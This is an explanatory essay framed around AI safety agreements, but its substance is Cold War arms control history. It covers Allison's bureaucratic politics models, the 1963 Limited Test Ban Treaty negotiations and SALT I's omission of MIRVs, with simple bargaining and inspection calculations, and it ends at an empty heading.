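# How government agencies and company divisions can block or weaken AI safety agreements

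## Why a leader's approval does not settle an agreement

AI safety agreements are commitments to limit how people build, test or use artificial intelligence. Governments make them with one another, companies make them with governments, and some companies adopt them alone. A president or chief executive usually announces the commitment, but armed services, intelligence agencies, ministries and company divisions have to carry it out, and some of these stand to lose money or freedom of action if they comply. According to the theory of bureaucratic politics, government decisions result from bargaining among officials whose positions reflect their organisations' interests. Most of the evidence comes from Cold War arms control, where many archives are open and many participants wrote memoirs. The AI record is only a few years old, and part of it is secret.

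An agency can depart from a leader's decision within days. On 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. The next day the British ambassador suggested intercepting Soviet ships closer to the island, to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to think. Kennedy agreed at once and gave the order over the Navy's protests. Published accounts ended there, but Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, checked the ships' positions. The first boarding took place 180 miles northeast of Nassau. He calculated that the destroyer involved must have been stationed on the Navy's original arc, 500 miles from Cuba, and concluded that the Navy had never moved the line.

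Allison admitted that parts of this reconstruction were speculative, and his chronology has a known weakness. The National Security Archive's *Week 1* (2008) quotes a Navy captain's note that puts the Soviet ships' turn for home on 23 October, a day before Allison has them stopping. Still, if he was right about the line, a president at the height of a nuclear crisis gave a direct order and the Navy did not carry it out. Allison thought it quite probable that the Navy's resistance forced Kennedy to let one or more Soviet ships through the blockade. An arms agreement requires a bigger concession than moving a line of ships, because an organisation must give up weapons or activities that it exists to provide.

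### Three ways to explain what a government does

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, used the crisis to compare three models of government decisions. He set them out in the 1968 paper, a shorter 1969 article, and the 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. He asked readers to imagine watching a chess game on a screen without seeing the players. Most people would assume that a single player was following a plan. After several games, a careful observer might begin to suspect that a loose alliance of organisations was playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or that several players shared power over the pieces and bargained over the moves.

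Model I, which Allison called the rational policy model, treats a nation as a single player that has goals, compares its options and picks the best one. According to this model, the United States chose a blockade because it was a middle course between doing nothing and attacking, left the next decision to Khrushchev, and confined any fighting to the Caribbean, where the US Navy was far stronger.

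Model II, organisational process, treats government action as the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures. Allison wrote that leaders can disturb these organisations but cannot substantially control them. In one of his examples, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, stood in the Navy's command room and asked what the Navy would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Admiral George Anderson waved the manual of Navy regulations in his face and shouted, "It's all in there."

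Model III covers bureaucratic politics in the strict sense, meaning bargaining among the people at the top of the organisations, who have different jobs and unequal power. The result is often one that none of them would have chosen. Allison adopted the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit. In the postwar dispute over the B-36 bomber, the Navy's Admiral Arthur Radford told Congress that the aircraft was "a bad gamble with national security", while the secretary of the Air Force praised its power to destroy distant targets that armies might need years to reach. Both men may have been sincere, but their positions were predictable from the services they worked for.

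When a government fails to conclude a treaty that its leader praised, a Model I analyst asks what national interest the treaty would have harmed. A Model II analyst looks for the routines that continued despite the leader's praise, and a Model III analyst looks for the officials who stood to lose and what they had to bargain with. The models are more useful for raising such questions than for answering them. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that all three need substantial reformulation.

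### What organisations protect

Model III needs an account of what officials want. Morton Halperin, who served in the Pentagon and then on the staff of the National Security Council (the president's coordinating body for foreign and defence policy) in the 1960s, supplied one in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*. He argues that a decision that looks like a deliberate signal to another country may be a shaky compromise between rival parts of the government, each defending its missions, budget and autonomy.

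Mission is the easiest to see. At a panel recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Diplomacy and Security* (2006), Halperin presented the book's second edition and remarked that no secretary of the Air Force had ever opposed a new manned bomber. The service sees flying bombers as its purpose. It does not always get its way, though. Peter Roman studied the Air Force's attempt to develop a new bomber at the start of the missile age and found that civilians imposed their own view.

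Allison cites Kennedy's first defence budget, which raised the Air Force's funding by about 4 percent but cut its share of the total. The Air Force reacted with an outburst that puzzled civilians in the Pentagon. Organisations watch their share of the budget because it measures their standing against their rivals.

Disputes over autonomy can cause harmful delays even when everyone agrees on the goal. On 4 October 1962, US officials approved a reconnaissance flight over western Cuba, where they suspected missile sites, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. Some of the delay came from the State Department, which feared the consequences of losing an aircraft, and some came from a quarrel between the Air Force and the CIA over whose pilots and planes to use.

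Halperin thought these interests could also push against the use of force. He said the Defense Department normally opposes going to war because it knows the dangers best. He also did not think an official's position fully determines his views. In 2006, when Robert Gates, a career CIA official, was about to take over the Pentagon, Halperin pointed to him as a test of whether a new job would change a man's views about who should run intelligence operations.

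Arms control involves the "expertise and equities" (stakes) of every key national security agency, according to *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland, 2001). US departments settle a common position for the president through the interagency process, a round of meetings and papers that the National Security Council coordinates. The process has sometimes broken down, in some cases because participants ignored it.

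### What the leader cannot see

A leader who delegates work to an agency or division faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. The agent (the agency or division) has different interests from the principal (the leader) and knows more about the work. The agent can slant its advice before a decision and put less effort into carrying it out afterwards, and the leader can detect either only by devoting time and staff to checking.

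The air strike that Kennedy did not order shows how the first kind of advantage works. He and most of his advisers initially favoured a "surgical" strike on the missile sites alone. Air Force planners prepared a much larger attack, with as many as five hundred sorties, and on 21 October their commander told Kennedy that even a surgical strike could not promise better than 90 percent effectiveness. According to Allison, that estimate was not based on careful study. The planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and ruled out the small strike for that reason. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days, and the small strike became an option again. The Air Force had planned as it always did, for complete destruction of the target, so nobody need have lied. But the president lacked a real option for a week because one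 organisation was the only source of the estimate. Test bans create the same dependence, since the laboratories that design warheads also advise on whether warheads stay reliable without tests.

After a leader makes a decision, agencies still have to comply with it. A president has little time to check whether they do and leaves most of the checking to aides. Allison noticed that leaders often have to keep a decision vague to win agreement, so that different people can support it for different reasons, but that this makes the decision hard to enforce. An agency that delays can say it understood the decision differently. Leaders also control few of the rewards and penalties that matter to career officials.

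### How organisations stop or weaken an agreement

Organisations use these advantages mainly through seven mechanisms. The hypothetical cases all involve one invented treaty, under which a president and a rival power would stop flight tests of a new missile.

| Mechanism | Meaning | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | An organisation prevents its leader from proposing, concluding or ratifying an agreement the leader wants. | The defence ministry refuses to clear the draft, and the offer never leaves the capital. |
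| Hollowing out | The agreement survives in name, but exemptions, weak terms or poor execution remove much of its effect. | The text bans tests of "operational" missiles, and no missile becomes operational until its tests are over. |
| Withheld endorsement | An organisation refuses the public support that a leader needs to get an agreement approved. | The service chiefs tell the legislature that they take no position, and wavering members vote no. |
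| Price of support | An organisation obtains programmes, money or weaker terms in return for its endorsement. | The chiefs endorse the treaty after the president promises them a new bomber. |
| Unacceptable condition | An organisation adds a demand that it expects the other side to refuse. | The ministry insists on permanent inspectors inside the rival's missile factories. |
| Displacement | Restricted activity moves into a channel that the agreement still permits. | The missile engineers move to a space-launch programme and test the same engines there. |
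| Exemption | One organisation gets permission to continue what a general rule forbids. | The treaty lets the navy go on testing "for safety purposes". |

The ways of blocking or weakening an agreement overlap in practice. Enough exemptions will leave an agreement with little effect, and agencies and divisions often give their support only in return for weaker terms. It is hardest to prove that a condition was meant to be unacceptable, because that depends on what the people who proposed it expected. A demand for factory inspectors may come from officials who want the talks to fail, or from officials who fear cheating and can think of no other way to check that the parties keep the agreement.

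### The price of an endorsement

A withheld endorsement looks weak beside a veto. A little arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose a leader values a treaty at 10 and values failure at zero. With the military's endorsement the treaty has an 80 percent chance of ratification, and without it 30 percent. The military offers its endorsement in return for weaker terms, which lower the treaty's value to the leader by an amount c. The leader does at least as well by accepting as long as

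0.8 × (10 − c) ≥ 0.3 × 10

The right-hand side is 3, so 10 − c must be at least 3.75, and c can be at most 6.25. An adviser with no formal power to block the treaty can therefore remove more than three-fifths of its value before the leader would rather proceed without the endorsement. More generally, if p is the chance of ratification with the endorsement and q the chance without it, the leader will give up at most a share 1 − q/p of the treaty's value. The adviser effectively has a veto when q is zero, but can remove at most 2.5 when q rises to 60 percent.

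Defeat usually hurts a leader as well. If a failed ratification is worth −2 instead of zero, the limit on c rises from 6.25 to 7.5, because the leader has more reason to avoid the risk of defeat.

These figures are upper limits, and the outcome of the bargain depends on what the military wants. In the harshest case, the military loses exactly what the leader gains. If it refuses to endorse the treaty, its expected loss is 0.3 × 10, or 3. It will accept no deal that leaves it worse off than that, so it will hold out for the full 6.25. But the leader can also leave the treaty's terms unchanged and offer the military a new bomber for its endorsement, to be provided whether or not the treaty passes. Suppose the bomber leaves the leader worse off by 1 and the military better off by 6. The military's expected loss from endorsing is then 8 − 6 = 2, and the leader's expected gain is 8 − 1 = 7. Both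 do better than they would without a deal. This is one reason why the military so often gets new weapons in return for its support, and why an agreement's text can stay intact while new programmes outside it undo much of the restraint.

### Miller's case against domestic politics

The strongest general statement of the problem is *Politics over Promise* (1984), in which Steven Miller, a security scholar at Harvard, argued that domestic politics had limited arms control as much as any other factor. He reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations. The theorists who founded the field around 1960 worried about whether governments would accept arms control as part of security policy, whether anyone could monitor compliance, and whether the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously. By 1984 Miller thought the answer to all three was broadly yes, and that satellites had removed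 much of the need for inspectors on the ground. Yet between 1971 and 1980, with strategic arms talks under way for most of the decade, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the number of Soviet ones tripled.

Miller's argument by elimination is risky. He conceded that Soviet obstinacy, mismatched forces, new technology and allied sensitivities were also serious obstacles, and judged only that they had not proved insurmountable. His "domestic" factors also include elections, Congress and public opinion as well as agencies. His thesis therefore supports the view that bureaucratic opposition matters, but does not show how much.

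Miller's account of how the opposition works is more useful. The executive branch first drafts a position, and the Senate later votes on ratification. Anyone who can influence the Senate vote therefore has leverage over the drafting. Presidents believe they need the support of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, who advise the president and testify to Congress, so they shape their proposals to suit the Chiefs. In the case of SALT I, the US-Soviet strategic arms agreements of 1972, the Chiefs and the secretary of defense made a broad programme of new strategic weapons a fairly explicit condition of their support. According to Miller, the Chiefs generally endorse treaties in the end because they have already got what they needed. Their supportive testimony at a Senate hearing is thus poor evidence that the military did not influence a treaty.

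Miller added that the obstacles that deny the United States good agreements also protect it from bad ones. The value of 10 in the invented bargain is the leader's estimate, and leaders can be wrong about what a treaty is worth or whether anyone can verify it. An organisation that resists may be defending its budget, or it may be the only one that has studied the technical details, and often both are true.

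### Three rival explanations

Even a well-documented objection from an agency does not prove that the agency caused an agreement to fail. The leader may never have wanted the limit, or may have wanted other things more. In 1976 President Gerald Ford put the nearly completed SALT II treaty on hold while he fought Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, a decision he later regretted. The election is enough to explain the delay, even without Pentagon opposition. Researchers can look instead at what a leader said in private before the agencies objected, and at what he was willing to give up for the agreement afterwards. A leader's final position can mislead, since leaders scale back their aims in advance. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a partial ban in 1963, because he could not win over the Joint Chiefs and believed that the Senate would not ratify a treaty without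 their support.

An agreement may omit a limit because the other side refused it. SALT I did not limit missiles carrying several warheads that can strike different targets (MIRVs), and the participants disagreed about why. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, blamed the Soviets for preventing serious discussion. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, concluded that the United States had never been willing to negotiate seriously for a ban, largely because its military had no interest in one. Both men had inside knowledge of the talks and reputations to protect, so the texts of the offers are better evidence than either memoir. A refusal is weak evidence of what the other side wanted if the only proposal it received contained an unacceptable condition.

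Or the legislature may have been ready to reject the agreement anyway. Thirty-four senators out of a hundred can block a treaty, and in 1979 even some who sympathised with SALT II were glad to avoid a vote on it. The military's opposition matters here only if its endorsement could have changed the outcome. If ratification has a 30 percent chance with or without the endorsement, the endorsement makes no difference and gives the adviser no bargaining power. If the chance drops from 80 percent to 30 because the Chiefs decline to speak up, their opposition takes effect through the Senate's rejection.

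## The nuclear test ban under Eisenhower and Kennedy, 1957 to 1963

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Presidents Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy had both hoped for a ban on all nuclear tests, but the treaty left underground testing legal, and the United States kept developing weapons that way. Some accounts blame the US military for the failure to ban underground tests and others blame the Soviet government. The declassified papers contain some evidence for each view.

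### What testing was for

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, developed the country's nuclear weapons at its laboratories, chiefly Los Alamos and Livermore. Designers needed tests to find out whether a new weapon worked, so a ban threatened the laboratories' main work. Livermore was especially keen on small battlefield weapons. The AEC also hoped to dig a new Panama Canal with nuclear explosives, which one White House aide thought would need "dozens or hundreds of shots".

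The armed services wanted better warheads. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of 65 declassified documents on the negotiations, contains an Air Force list from October 1961 that includes warheads for the Minuteman missile. The Air Force's advisers also suggested looking at bombs of 1,000 megatons, each equal to a billion tons of TNT. According to Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011), the Chiefs also wanted to learn how high-altitude explosions disrupt radar and communications, and at what range a nuclear warhead could destroy an incoming missile. Civilians saw benefits in testing too. In May 1961 McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought new tests might save tens of billions of dollars on warheads and missiles.

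A long pause also made testing harder to resume. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs asked to keep the task force that ran the tests, but the administration overruled them and dissolved it. When the United States prepared to resume atmospheric testing in 1961, it had to rebuild the force. The company that made cables for the test sites had stopped producing them and took months to start again.

### Eisenhower's new advisers

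Eisenhower saw advantages in a test moratorium as early as May 1954, when he complained to the National Security Council that people took Americans for "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), fervently supported testing, and he and senior Pentagon officials believed it kept the United States ahead. Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose the AEC, and the question stayed deadlocked until 1958.

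The public feared fallout, the radioactive debris that atmospheric tests spread around the world. Supporters of testing responded that future "clean" bombs could produce very little, though early versions produced much more fallout than the Hiroshima bomb. They also said the Soviets would test in secret under a treaty. Edward Teller, Livermore's director, argued that a country could muffle the shock of an underground explosion. Carson Mark of Los Alamos disagreed, so even the weapons laboratories were not unanimous.

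In the autumn of 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Eisenhower turned to other experts. He appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and set up a science advisory committee in the White House. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes how the committee challenged the Pentagon and the AEC, advising Eisenhower that a ban could be monitored and would serve American security. In March 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that it expected the United States to lead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year. The panel admitted that underground tests would be hard to detect.

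Strauss, by then out of office, went to see Eisenhower on 20 August 1958 to argue against a moratorium. Eisenhower replied that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". Two days later he announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

The science advisers deserve only part of the credit. The Soviet Union had halted its tests in March, which put heavy political pressure on the United States. Scientists from both blocs had also just agreed in Geneva that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT). The testers also benefited from the delay before talks opened on 31 October, which all three countries used to carry out last-minute tests.

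### Faulty earthquake data

The three countries stopped testing for nearly three years, but the treaty talks ran into trouble within months, partly because of a mistake. In December 1958 the Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear weapons analysed new American underground explosions and concluded that telling them from earthquakes would be much harder than the Geneva experts had thought. Its estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes was far too high. Soviet scientists challenged it, and some Air Force scientists also had doubts. But the office kept its work so secret that nobody found the error for several years, as Burr and Montford recount. The mistake seems to have been honest, but a president had again depended on one organisation for a crucial number, and the error helped those who wanted to keep testing.

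Another problem, that tests might be hidden underground, was real. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a bomb set off in a huge cavity would send a much weaker shock through the surrounding rock. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian as science adviser, told Eisenhower that a cavity might weaken the signal by a factor of 200, making a 100-kiloton test look like one of half a kiloton. Bethe confirmed the theory, although the engineering would be very difficult, since even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Because he had heard this from his own adviser, the AEC's self-interest cannot account for his conclusion.

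In January 1959 the AEC's new chairman, John McCone, proposed banning atmospheric tests and permitting underground ones until the two sides had solved the verification problem. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, objected that the Soviets would break off the talks and blame the United States. By April, with Dulles in hospital, Eisenhower had offered the Soviets something close to McCone's plan, and they rejected it, saying they wanted a comprehensive ban. The treaty signed in 1963 was in substance what McCone had proposed four years earlier.

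Eisenhower came closest to a broader agreement in 1960. The United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. Eisenhower also accepted a temporary moratorium on the smaller tests, against the advice of the AEC and the Pentagon. The leaders were due to settle the remaining points at a summit in Paris that May, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

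Moscow resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and Kennedy ordered underground tests within days. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) judges the moratorium a success that ended in failure. It attributes the trouble partly to domestic pressure to resume testing, doubts about verification, and the competition for world opinion. The Pentagon pressed hard for tests. In the spring of 1961 the Joint Chiefs had recommended resuming underground tests unannounced and, if anyone detected them, linking them to earthquake research. A deputy to McNamara rejected the cover story, and Kennedy resisted the pressure to resume testing until the Soviets had tested three times.

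### The Joint Chiefs' objections

The Chiefs' position hardened under Kennedy. Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, reports that they supported the draft treaty the United States proposed in April 1961. He worked on the talks for that small agency and calls the draft comprehensive, although it exempted underground tests below magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union then set off at least 45 explosions in a test series in autumn 1961. In December the Chiefs told the Pentagon's civilian leaders that a test ban would be "most emphatically" against American interests. A committee of weapons experts later found that an early review of the Soviet tests had significantly overestimated Soviet capabilities, but the Chiefs kept asking for more American tests.

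In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a comprehensive treaty with no exemption for small explosions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were lukewarm, and by April 1963 they had stated that any treaty was against the national interest unless it set a threshold below which the United States could legally test. They thought a ban on tests too small to detect would invite the Soviets to evade it. They also argued that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority only through energetic testing "in all environments", which is an objection to any test ban, however well the parties can verify it.

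McNamara drew the opposite conclusion from the same balance of forces. He reasoned that if the United States was ahead, a total ban would lock in its lead, and a little Soviet cheating would not critically harm American security. By February 1963 he had broken with the Chiefs on key points. The following month his aide Paul Nitze found most of their proposed changes to the draft desirable but concluded that a treaty containing all of them would be impossible to negotiate. Together, the Chiefs' demands would have amounted to an unacceptable condition. But their fear of cheating explains those demands at least as well as a wish to wreck the talks does. They had also complained that they often had only three days to review a draft.

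### How many inspections

The public dispute was over on-site inspections. Distant seismometers could detect an underground shock but often could not show whether an earthquake or a bomb had caused it. The United States wanted the right to send teams to inspect the sites of some suspicious shocks. The Soviet government called this espionage, with some justification, because Eisenhower and his advisers valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed country.

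The offers below come from Burr and Montford, the Joint Chiefs of Staff history and the National Academies.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of unidentified shocks | 3 |
| August 1962 | Number left open | None |
| December 1962 to January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
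| Mid-July 1963 | None needed for a limited treaty | None |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect one in five of the unidentified shocks above the threshold, which implies about 100 such shocks a year. A rough calculation gives an idea of what was at stake. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among 100 unidentified shocks, and inspectors chose shocks at random and always recognised a test site. With n inspections, the chance of catching at least one test is

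1 − C(95, n) / C(100, n)

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n shocks out of m. This comes to about 68 percent for 20 inspections, 31 percent for seven and 14 percent for three.

Inspectors could improve on these odds by picking the most suspicious shocks. They would do worse if they missed the evidence, and in 1959 one of the American negotiators' scientific advisers called the chance of a successful inspection "very small". New research in 1962 found fewer small Soviet earthquakes than experts had assumed, so a given number of inspections would cover a larger share of the doubtful cases. The drop from 20 to seven therefore had some technical basis. But none of the proposed numbers would have made detection nearly certain, and the case for seven or for three depended on how much risk of exposure would deter cheating.

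A misunderstanding made things worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev had used up political capital on a figure he thought was agreed, and was furious when the Americans refused it.

How far Kennedy would have gone is less clear. Burr and Montford report that in January 1963 he authorised his negotiator to settle for five. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, he ruled on 8 February that six was "rock-bottom". The National Academies report that some participants saw five as the logical compromise, but that neither leader apparently felt politically secure enough to propose it. These accounts are compatible if Kennedy was willing to accept five but never formally offered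 it.

### The limited treaty and its price

The United States and Britain proposed a second draft in August 1962 that would ban tests everywhere except underground. It needed no inspectors, because existing instruments could detect tests in the other environments. The Soviet Union rejected it. By June 1963 senior American officials were reluctant to publish their latest draft of a comprehensive ban, because they feared the Joint Chiefs of Staff would criticise it before Congress. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept the limited ban.

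The Chiefs at first opposed even the limited treaty. At a National Security Council meeting on 9 July, their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, reported that each of them considered it against the national interest, and he asked for a review. McNamara opposed a review. Kennedy declared the matter settled, saying that "such a ban is to the advantage of the U.S." Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and negotiators initialled the treaty ten days later.

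Kennedy could overrule the Chiefs on whether to sign, but he still needed their testimony in the Senate. On 12 August, a week after the signing, they agreed to support the treaty if the administration accepted four safeguards:

1. an "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
2. continued support for the weapons laboratories, to ensure steady progress in weapons technology;
3. readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it;
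4. better means of monitoring nuclear activity abroad.

The Chiefs obtained programmes outside the treaty in return for their support, and the treaty's text did not change. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, later called this a "high price". The safeguards on testing, laboratories and readiness protected activities that the treaty might otherwise have weakened, and only the monitoring safeguard dealt with cheating. The readiness programme alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. The AEC had drafted a plan for it in February 1963, when the administration was still seeking a comprehensive ban and already looking for ways to win over the Chiefs and the laboratories.

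The National Academies call the Chiefs' support an important factor and say it was uncertain until the administration formally agreed to the safeguards. At the hearings, laboratory representatives stressed the technical limits of testing only underground, and Teller attacked the treaty outright. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Approval required two-thirds of the 99 votes, or 66, so the treaty would have failed if 15 supporters had switched sides. Hostile testimony from the Chiefs might have moved that many. But the treaty was popular by then, and the final margin is a poor measure of the risk Kennedy faced in the spring.

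### Testing moves underground

The weapons programme was ready for a ban on atmospheric tests. In October 1961, the AEC's chairman told Kennedy that underground testing would continue, despite its higher cost, partly to improve techniques in case of such a ban. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that in August 1963, before the Senate had voted, the Pentagon and the AEC began preparing underground tests with higher yields.

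The United States had carried out close to 200 tests by September 1961, and in 1962 it exploded another 36 weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. After the treaty it exploded none in the atmosphere, while underground tests became routine. This is a clear case of displacement. The first safeguard committed the president to keep the underground programme active. McNamara presented the result as an advantage, telling the West German chancellor that the treaty would leave the United States with nuclear technology that the Soviets could never obtain.

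The 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British atmospheric testing, and with it most new fallout, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground for years. It did much less to slow weapons development. It also relieved the public anxiety that had driven the campaign for a full ban, and serious negotiations on one did not resume until 1977, under President Jimmy Carter.

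### Who prevented a comprehensive ban?

Miller blames the Joint Chiefs, and there is good evidence that they limited what Kennedy could offer. Kennedy's officials hesitated to publish their own draft because of the Chiefs, and he was reluctant to propose five inspections partly because of opposition from the military, the laboratories and Congress. A comprehensive treaty would probably have failed in the Senate if the Chiefs had testified against it.

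The diplomatic papers suggest that Moscow blocked a comprehensive ban. The State Department summary describes the Soviet refusal to accept inspection and verification as a stumbling block throughout. When the American and British envoys raised a comprehensive ban on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered. An official history of the US arms control agency, held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), likewise says the treaty excluded underground tests because no further progress on them was possible. It dates the withdrawal of the inspection offer to after the signing, but the embassy's cable of 16 July supports the 15 July date.

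The Soviet position better explains the final outcome. When Kennedy's negotiator had authority to accept five inspections, the Soviets would discuss only two or three. Even if the two sides had agreed on a number, they would still have had to settle how inspectors would work and how many automatic seismic stations each country would accept. Even with the Chiefs' full support, Kennedy would have had no comprehensive treaty to sign that July unless he had been willing to accept three inspections or fewer.

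Miller's explanation works better for the years before. The Chiefs and the laboratories made American concessions slower and smaller, and by the time Kennedy had come down to seven inspections, Khrushchev felt that he had already been tricked. Goodby thinks Kennedy was right that the Senate would never accept two or three inspections after the United States had recently demanded 20. If so, part of the obstacle in 1963 was the demand for 20, which American officials had chosen in 1960 using earthquake estimates that turned out to be wrong. Bureaucratic opposition then looks like one of two barriers, either of which might have been enough on its own.

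Historians can establish from the archives what each side offered and what the Chiefs said about it. State Department historians have had access to the records of the Chiefs, the secretaries of defense and the arms control agency, and to high-level CIA documents. The Soviet side is much harder to judge. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his influence with his colleagues by agreeing to three inspections, which may have been true or a bargaining tactic. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. No American record of Dean's disputed conversation exists. Khrushchev never offered five inspections, so no document can establish whether Kennedy would have taken a treaty on those terms to the Senate over the Chiefs' objections.

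## SALT I and the multiple-warhead missiles it left out, 1969 to 1972

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow known together as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. One limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither limited MIRVs, and both countries later used them to add thousands of warheads without breaking the agreements. The Pentagon and Nixon both wanted to keep MIRVs, so it is harder than in Kennedy's case to tell how much the Pentagon's opposition to limiting them mattered.

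### What the two agreements limited

The ABM Treaty limited anti-ballistic missiles, interceptors built to destroy incoming warheads. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one at a field of missile silos, with 100 interceptors at each. Two hundred interceptors could not stop a large attack, so each country remained exposed to the other's retaliation. Supporters thought this made war less likely, because neither government could strike first and count on its defences to stop the response.

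The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. A Department of Defense history gives the ceilings as 1,618 intercontinental missiles and 62 missile submarines for the Soviet Union, and 1,054 missiles and 44 submarines for the United States. According to the history, the higher Soviet ceilings offset American advantages in warheads, accuracy and multiple-warhead (MIRV) technology. Because the agreement limited launchers and not warheads, a missile with ten warheads counted the same as a missile with one.

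### Why MIRVs were dangerous

Putting several warheads on each missile can give both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. For example, two rivals might each keep 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and each warhead might have a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all its missiles destroys about 700 silos and has no missiles left, while its victim still has 300. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at each silo, which takes 667 missiles and destroys about 91 percent of the silos. The attacker then has 333 missiles with about 1,000 warheads, and its victim has 90 missiles with 270.

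Submarines make the real balance safer than this because an attacker cannot find most of them, but both countries relied heavily on missiles in silos. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that in 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected the Soviet Union to be able to put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, or three for every American silo.

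A ban also had to come early, because satellites and radar could follow flight tests, but once a country had installed MIRVs, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 it had carried out seven tests on its Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the following year. Officials who wanted to keep MIRVs only had to prolong the debate until the tests were over.

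Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, had approved the MIRV programme in 1965, partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. By 1968 he and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to ban MIRVs. They expected the military to resist, so they kept quiet about it while the departments settled a position for the talks. The Joint Chiefs had already insisted that a ban on MIRV tests would need on-site inspection, although there was evidence that satellites could verify it. Johnson's instructions allowed for a ban later, but the talks did not open during his presidency because Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia that August. This episode is the best evidence in the history of the proposed MIRV ban of military pressure on a president who was open to it.

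### Control from the White House

Nixon wanted to recover some of the nuclear superiority the United States had in the early 1960s. He also recognised that the public, weary of Vietnam, did not want a bigger arms race. MIRVs would let the United States put more warheads on missiles it already had. In October 1969 he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

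Nixon and Kissinger ran SALT from the White House. In July 1969 they set up the Verification Panel, a committee of the National Security Council that first studied how well the United States could monitor an agreement and later reviewed every technical question in the talks. The panel met nearly fifty times, and the White House issued 17 sets of instructions to the negotiators, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official documents. The departments had many chances to argue their positions, but they did not make the decisions. In April 1970 even Kissinger's own Soviet specialist, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, threatened to leave. He complained in a letter that Kissinger had "excluded me from meaningful participation" in preparing for the talks, as quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

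From February 1969, Kissinger also met secretly with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without involving the departments. In January 1971 Gerard Smith, who led both the American delegation and the arms control agency, suggested banning ABM systems altogether, which would have weakened the case for MIRVs. Two days later Kissinger proposed to Dobrynin that the Soviets keep their defences around Moscow while the United States built three sites to protect its missiles. That May, Nixon announced a deal Kissinger and Dobrynin had worked out, under which the two sides would conclude an ABM agreement together with some limits on offensive weapons. When the chief Soviet negotiator sounded Smith out about a full ABM ban in July, Nixon would not let Smith offer one, saying it would endanger the May deal.

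State Department historians call the departments, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs "strong bureaucratic players" in SALT but not "the key voices". That judgement seems right for MIRVs, though a White House that excludes its agencies still has to worry about what they will tell the Senate.

### The MIRV offers of 1970

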